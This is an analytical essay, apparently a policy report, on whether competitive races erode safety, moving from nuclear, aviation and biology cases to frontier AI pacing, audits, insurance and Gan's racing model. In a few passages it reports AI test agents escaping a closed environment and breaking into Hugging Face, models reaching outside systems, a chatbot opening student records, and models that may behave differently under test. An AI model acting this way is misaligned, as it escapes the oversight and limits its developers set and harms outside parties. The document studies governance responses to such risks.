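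An industry body can weaken the motive companies had for setting it up. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. This was good for members' reputations, but companies have less reason to insist that a rival operate safely if its accidents hurt them less.

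### The problem of choosing disasters

Most of the cases are in the table because something went wrong. Races that ended safely leave fewer documents and attract fewer historians, so we cannot use the table to estimate how often a race leads to an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They chose disasters with exceptionally full records, of a kind that intact organisations do not release, and say their cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often.

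Work can also be unsafe without competition. Some disasters in the table involved no commercial competition, because state organisations ran Windscale, Soyuz and the space shuttle. Windscale and Soyuz were part of races between countries, but the shuttle had no close rival in 1986 and still flew under severe production pressure. The crews who slept on duty at Peach Bottom worked for a company with a local monopoly.

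Barkett and colleagues support their broader argument with a review of 33 studies. They say it found consistent evidence of the same mechanisms in every industry examined, and suggest that these mechanisms are part of managing risk under competitive pressure. The review supports a weaker claim. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers that used "normalization of deviance" or similar terms. They found 147 and kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries. One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped them into seven themes. Four concerned the organisation: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The others were growing tolerance of risk, a lack of bad consequences, and the response to early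 warnings.

All seven themes appeared across the main groups of industries, but unevenly. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Growing tolerance of risk came up in eight of the nine papers on energy and processing industries, but in only three of the healthcare papers.

Sedlar and colleagues' search found papers by researchers who already thought the idea of drift applied, so the papers are weak evidence of how common drift is or which organisations avoid it. The reviewers did not grade the papers' quality because most discussed concepts or reused existing data. Only one paper was specifically about nuclear power, and it was conceptual. Two were about aviation. Sedlar and colleagues call their own framework preliminary and untested.

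Many of the review's examples also involve no competitor. Firefighters skipped safety checks to enter damaged buildings sooner, and train drivers took shortcuts to make up lost time. Some hospital staff disconnected patients' monitors before an operation had ended so that they could free the room. These examples illustrate production pressure and the normalization of deviance well, but they are not evidence that competition causes either.

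### Comparing more competition with less

Studies that follow a whole industry, including companies that had no disaster, give a fairer test. The airline and power-plant studies found weak effects or none. In Rose's data, accident risk did not rise after airline deregulation. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents, but among large airlines higher profits were associated with more. Hausman found that safety improved at reactors sold into competitive markets, while Lei and Tsai found a much smaller and less certain improvement.

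Competition may even improve conduct. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, Chen, Tian, Xu and Zhang report that American companies facing more competition committed less misconduct. Misconduct also fell in industries where a large tariff cut suddenly brought in foreign rivals, which makes it less likely that well-behaved companies just happened to be in competitive markets. Companies facing more competition also tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates.

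But injury rates can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. BP reported that its injuries and spills fell by about 75% between 1999 and 2009, a period that included the Texas City explosion. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had not distinguished ordinary workplace accidents, such as slips and sprains, from failures of dangerous equipment. Hausman's data on small failures at reactors may also be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

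The effect of competition on safety also depends on what customers want. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and garages that failed a customer's car were more likely to lose that customer. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution mostly affects other people. Airline passengers, by contrast, want a safe flight because they are on the aircraft. Competition seems most likely to harm safety when the buyer gains from leniency and most of the damage falls on other people.

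Unlike these markets, scientific publishing is often a race to finish first, because the first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database that scores each result for accuracy. Hill and Stein used facts known before the work began to predict how many citations each structure would attract. Structures near the top of the predicted range were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average result down to roughly the bottom quarter.

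Work on important proteins might have been lower in quality because those proteins were harder to work out, so Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, which suggests that racing caused part of the decline. In their survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks on a project described as more competitive.

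The research on protein structures is the best evidence that a race itself, and not just a tight budget, reduces checking. But the researchers were competing mostly for scientific credit, and they didn't need a regulator's approval to publish. Other teams also recovered most of the lost quality later by repeating experiments, at a typical cost of $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or about 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments. Unlike a poor protein structure, the paralysis that Cutter's vaccine caused could not be corrected later.

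## The race among frontier AI companies and what restrains it

The race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is close, and the prize is enormous. The main American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese companies are not far behind. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

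Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). With gaps this small, a company that spends a few extra months on testing could lose its lead.

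### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best public measurement of the pace comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on a benchmark index that had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

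If the pace has doubled, waiting six weeks now gives up as much progress as waiting three months did before.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. This secrecy is itself a harm caused by the race. METR could still publish its conclusions, including an unwelcome one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

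### Signs of cut corners and signs of restraint

Most of the leading companies publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several have made a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2025 framework had a comparable clause in a footnote. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework to separate what it would do alone from what it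 thought the whole industry should do.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards protect the public much less if a rival sells an equally dangerous model without them. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems. These incidents alone do not show that competition was to blame, and companies that disclose their failures can look worse than those that keep quiet. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's incidents, which is more direct evidence of production pressure.

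Many employees believe the race limits what their companies can do. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research everywhere at once. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

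Yet companies have also accepted delays. OpenAI paused model training after its July incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

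Shelving a finished model is expensive when rivals are a few months behind, so OpenAI's decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that they would do so when a company is under less scrutiny. OpenAI was being watched closely after the summer's incidents, and another release that went wrong could have hurt it more than a short delay. It also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

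### Laws that ask for disclosure

A California law in force since January 2026 makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for companies worth a trillion dollars. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop more capable models.

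The federal government has mostly opposed state regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order as protecting innovation from costly and inconsistent state laws. A June 2026 order led to a federal framework for reviewing frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily and the framework is confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it. Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have made review mandatory.

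### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's July incident had convinced him that a more capable system with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

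The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company and can watch training and internal use. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

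Its rivals replied within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, disagreed. Public agreement committed the other three to very little, because none of them had promised to slow down by any particular amount.

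Amodei was more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants a law requiring companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and training, and companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

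Anthropic had also begun to slow down slightly on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls these measures experiments and has not promised to keep them.

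The law he proposes would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, at least four times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. In the two-maker example, too, a maker accepts a much longer delay if its rival has to accept it. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's shorter wait, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Nvidia and the five main American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino lists its four layers of control:

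- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and leaves open whether the government should turn the measures into law. It does not require companies to publish their audit results or limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu.

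The accord's second, third and fourth layers at least give people outside the development team a reason to ask questions, whereas Boeing employees who worried about MCAS had no duty to tell the FAA. But an AI company's auditor and board committee will have no regulator to back them if managers refuse to act.

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American antitrust law usually treats competitors who agree to restrict their output as a cartel, whatever their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An agreement between AI companies to train weaker models or delay training might look like a similar restriction.

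The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead thinks this risk could deter even cooperation that clearly helps, such as joint safety tests. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), he looks for ways to allow such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei has suggested that the government issue waivers.

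The economist Li Gan, whose work on racing was discussed earlier, sees more room for an agreement. Gan points out that the authorities, under Justice Department guidance, weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards instead of condemning them automatically. An agreement about research or safety is also easier to defend than one about prices. If companies moved computing power away from research, customers might get more service from existing models but would wait longer for better ones. Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

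### What Gan's model adds

In November 2026, Gan published a model to estimate how much a race speeds up AI development and how much danger that adds. It covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each of three companies uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and research on more capable models.

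Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, so slower progress helps by allowing more time for research. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three companies hoped to gain. Otherwise, they compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value. A company that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning it.

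Each company keeps slowing down only while another month of delay removes enough danger. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period, on a scale where 1% is roughly a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for every company, another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25% on this scale, because that is the cost of receiving the profits a month later. The prize does not affect this decision, since one of the three companies will win it anyway.

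For a racing company, a month's delay is worthwhile only if it removes about 8.3% of the danger. The company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because each company contributes a third of the total. This triples the reduction needed to justify waiting, from 0.25% to 0.75%. Losing ground in the contest for the prize raises it by another 7.5 percentage points.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
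|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, unlimited delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company adopts the research share in the last row, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring.

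The White House Accord does not slow the race in this model, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. But audits could make companies do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would also put more of their computing power into capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4%. By Gan's figures, an accord that changed safety budgets would be well worth having but would leave most of the danger in place.

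### How far to trust the numbers

The contrast between 18 and 69 months is less reliable than it looks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving the 18 months from competition. Gan then adjusted the value of a head start until racing companies chose to spend half their computing power on research. The model does produce the 69 months, but only if companies cut capability research almost to nothing. The model's common rule can be this strict because it ignores what customers lose by waiting for better AI. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

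The assumed level of danger affects the results most. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of only 5 to 10%, though these cover a wider range of futures and so are not directly comparable. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of the prize makes Gan's companies race at the assumed rate, so the model no longer fits its own starting point. It also fails to fit if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months. A 36-month takeoff gives much the same results as the main case.

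The model's more dependable result is that companies race faster than they would if they chose a pace together, as in the two-maker example. How much faster depends on numbers nobody knows.

Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors (2026) found, according to Gan, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing power, but the danger still rises with the number of rivals. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Armstrong and colleagues had found that extra teams could sometimes make a race safer, so the effect of adding teams depends on what the racers know and what they can choose.

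Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The companies can keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. This is more hopeful than Gan's main case, in which companies race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole takeoff and cannot change it in response to a rival, and Gan acknowledges that more flexible strategies could alter the result. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to keep. Embedded evaluators could therefore help companies slow down, as well as catching safety failures, because each company would have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly pulling ahead.

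### Self-interest and China

Some critics distrust the call to slow down because of who is making it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A speed limit on every company would suit the leader, which could keep its position with less effort. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require companies to give up commercial advantage.

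Sacks made a similar charge from the other side of politics. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said their proposals were otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. METR's finding in November seemed to support him. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubled pace with Amodei's words. But METR finished its work in October, before Anthropic delayed training, and the delay meets at least part of Sacks's challenge.

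A rule can be good even if it serves the interests of the companies that propose it. Power companies set up INPO to protect their own business, and it probably still made reactors safer. Karpf's objection applies most strongly to letting Anthropic or its rivals write the limits and decide who has broken them. Amodei's proposed law would give part of that job to government or licensed testers.

The other main objection, made by Sacks and other investors, is that slowing down would let China, a less careful adversary, catch up and take the lead. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He estimates that this leaves room for a delay of six to twelve months. In Gan's model, a 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which is only about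 two-fifths of the reduction an unlimited delay would bring. If the model is even roughly right, most of the benefit of delay depends on Chinese companies slowing down too, or on the United States having a longer lead.

Some people think the lead is longer. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, assumes that no other country can produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group's long-term plan puts international coordination first. American and Chinese officials have begun to talk, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

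## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Many proposals for governing the AI race copy an institution from an older field, and nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work say the two technologies differ too much. Governments built nuclear weapons in secret for military use, while private companies develop and sell AI software that has many uses.

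Hatz replies that a comparison can help even when the technologies differ, for example by warning against a plan that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and Chinese leaders might see a freeze on AI the same way if American companies were ahead at the time. This is a sensible use of history, but it cannot show that an institution borrowed from another field would work for AI, because that depends on what made the original work and whether AI companies are in a similar position.

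Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds one analogy helpful, between an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse the model, and Gibbons cites two experts who see nothing in the nuclear field comparable to releasing such a powerful tool to the public. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Civilian reactors and airliners are better models for domestic governance than nuclear weapons are.

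### Similarities and differences

AI companies, like reactor owners, can suffer from one another's accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, partly because one reckless company can push the rest to follow. Having only a few leading companies also makes an agreement easier to reach and to check. These companies all need physical inputs that a government can track. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that both nuclear explosions and large language models require such inputs, though it finds the two technologies more different than alike.

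Aircraft engineers know how much load a wing has to bear, and they can test one by bending it until it breaks. AI researchers have no such agreed test, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what an evaluation should measure is more contested in AI than in aviation or medicine. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, they would run into it about ten times a day.

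An airliner stays in service for decades, and every year of flying adds evidence about its safety. AI companies replace their best models within months and keep adjusting the ones they have released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

Most people who can judge frontier models work for the companies that build them. Barkett and colleagues argue that this expertise comes from building the models, so outsiders fall further behind every year. The FAA delegated certification to Boeing's employees for a similar reason. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can still learn a lot, but METR needed the company's permission.

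An AI model can do harm far from where it is being tested, before its release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Some AI releases also can't be reversed. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX, and Cutter could recall its vaccine, but anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. If a company publishes the weights or a thief steals them, nobody can retrieve every copy.

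The older industries learned much of what they know about safety from disasters. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for investigators to explain. Regulators who wait for such an accident may therefore never get the chance to write rules in response.

These differences do not excuse AI from existing standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI in military systems must meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical technology. That is reasonable when AI controls a familiar machine that already has standards. The argument helps less with a general-purpose model, because nobody has agreed on a threshold for one.

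### Approval before release

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Outside experts would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the model's release.

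Amodei himself raises an objection he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often know too little to write good rules, so their rules can be a burden without making anyone safer. He says this is why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency, and that the risks are now clear enough to justify more. Limiting approval to four risks also means testers have less to agree on. They can measure fairly directly whether a model can break into a protected computer, but loss of control is much harder to test because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently outside it.

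Waiting for approval hurts an AI company more than an aircraft maker, because AI models are sold for less time. A three-month review takes up less than 1% of the selling life of an airliner sold for 30 years, but half the selling life of a model replaced after six months. If every domestic company has to wait, none falls behind the others, but customers get new models later and foreign companies may not face the same delay.

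Requiring approval to release a model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Afterwards, Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add language about AI containment to the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for binding rules on independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release. Companies sometimes support a regulator for commercial reasons, as reactor makers did in the 1970s.

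*Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes an earlier study of AI in aviation, in which Will Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little sign that competition would overwhelm safety. Companies were trying AI first in route planning and maintenance, and were reluctant to use it in riskier roles until regulators had set standards. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. But these companies already needed approval from strict regulators, so the study is good evidence that companies can compete safely when they all have to meet minimum standards, but weak evidence about companies that don't.

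### Inspection by competitors

Simpson and colleagues drew lessons about voluntary safety programmes from aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that such programmes can be important for frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources. Most of their recommendations are for industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading AI companies. Bhardwaj also offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint.

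INPO's member companies rarely competed for customers, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without learning much that would hurt its business. AI companies compete on the knowledge an inspector would need to see. An OpenAI engineer who spent a week inspecting Anthropic might learn how to build a better model as well as how Anthropic tests one.

The companies could instead hire independent inspectors under strict confidentiality agreements, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors. This would protect secrets but lose one of the benefits of INPO, whose inspectors took good ideas back to their own companies. Chief executives could still meet once a year to compare their companies' grades.

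The NRC would be harder to replace. At Peach Bottom, INPO's worst grade had little effect until the NRC shut the plant. No American agency has clear authority to stop an unsafe AI project. RAND, which studied seven security regimes in American industries, also doubts that self-regulation is enough when companies are under competitive pressure, though it warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep out small companies. An AI version of INPO could start without a regulator and would probably find real problems, but would struggle to make an unwilling company fix them.

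### Reporting near misses and investigating accidents

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes a near miss she found as an auditor. A university chatbot meant to answer general questions had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it. August asks every organisation she audits for records of such events, and most have none. She writes that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company learned of the break-in at Hugging Face. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

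Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modeled on NASA's scheme for pilots. That scheme works because NASA cannot punish the pilots, and because a danger to one airline usually threatens others. AI companies probably share many dangers too, since they train and test their models in similar ways, but they have no equivalent of NASA to collect the reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says the field is in the early stages of building ways to share such information, and recommends learning from aviation and nuclear energy.

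Attackers could learn from a report how to exploit a weakness, and rivals could learn how a model works. The organisation collecting the reports could limit who sees them and publish nothing about a fault until the companies had fixed it. Anonymity is harder to copy from aviation, because thousands of pilots may fly the same route, but if only five AI companies report, readers may easily guess which one had the accident. Protection from penalties would therefore matter more than hiding names.

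Someone also has to decide which events count as incidents. Hatz cites a recommendation that developers decide this in advance. August wants a legal deadline for reports, and points out that under the European Union's AI Act a near miss that harmed nobody would not count as a serious incident. A bill in Congress would require incident reporting and outside audits. But in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

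Barkett and colleagues want an independent investigator like the NTSB for serious AI accidents. Investigators can usually work out why an aircraft crashed, but they may not be able to explain why a model acted as it did. They could still establish what the model did, who saw the warning signs and who decided to continue. Many of the most useful findings in the DC-10 and 737 MAX cases were of this kind.

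### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check the safety and security of frontier AI companies, much as many companies must have their accounts audited. Auditors would see confidential information, interview staff and examine how a company makes safety decisions, including how it uses unreleased models. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and the lowest matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors would see more and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

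Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, and a board that Congress created in 2002 after a series of scandals oversees the auditors of American public companies. AI has no equivalent of either. A simpler audit would check only whether a company follows its own frontier safety framework, which is often unclear to outsiders, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Such a review could start at once because it does not require agreement on what makes a model safe, but a company could pass by promising very little in its framework.

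Payment is another problem, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, as do the garages that test vehicle emissions. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one, and require a break before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. They also want to explore other ways of paying auditors. For example, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company.

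Brundage and colleagues propose keeping audits up to date with occasional deep reviews, new checks after major changes, and automatic monitoring in between.

### Insurance and liability

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions improve safety by more than the cover weakens it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could do this for frontier AI but is unlikely to without a law.

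American reactor owners must buy as much private insurance as they can get. If one owner's accident costs more than its insurance covers, all the owners must contribute, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that the leading companies jointly own. A company could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

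With only a few companies in this arrangement, each would have a stronger reason to watch the others, but a single large accident could bankrupt them all. If five companies split the cost of an accident equally, each would pay 20%, compared with about 4% if 26 companies did.

Insurers can price a risk even when it has little history. They began covering American reactors in the 1950s, when there was hardly any record of accidents. An insurer can start with a rough price, insist on precautions and adjust both as it learns. The size of the worst accident is a more serious limit than the lack of history. No insurer can pay for a catastrophe that destroys the insurer too, so insurance is better suited to accidents that are very costly but leave the economy working.

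Copied weights also make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Nuclear law usually makes the plant's operator liable, whoever caused the accident. If a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack, a similar rule would make the developer pay for something it could no longer control. That might discourage companies from publishing dangerous models, but it would also discourage them from publishing many harmless ones.

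### A pause like that of 1974

In July 2026 the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel Prize winners called for a global slowdown in AI development, according to August. The biologists of 1974 showed that scientists can stop before an accident, and frontier AI also has few leading laboratories. But the biologists had little money at stake and paused for only seven months, and most of the American ones relied on a single funder that could withhold their grants. August expects no AI pause because no company or country can risk stopping first.

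Governments could reduce this fear if they could check each other's compliance. The 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that each country could detect from outside. According to one study Hatz reviews, inspectors could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones by tracking advanced chips. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a country that copied another's model weights could skip most of the training.

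A narrower pause would be closer to the one by Berg and his colleagues, who postponed two kinds of experiment while other biology continued. AI companies might agree to postpone one dangerous kind of work, such as letting models carry out research on their successors without close human supervision. But this work may also speed the companies up most, so one that kept its promise while a rival cheated would lose a great deal. A pause among AI companies would therefore need inspections and penalties, which the biologists managed without.

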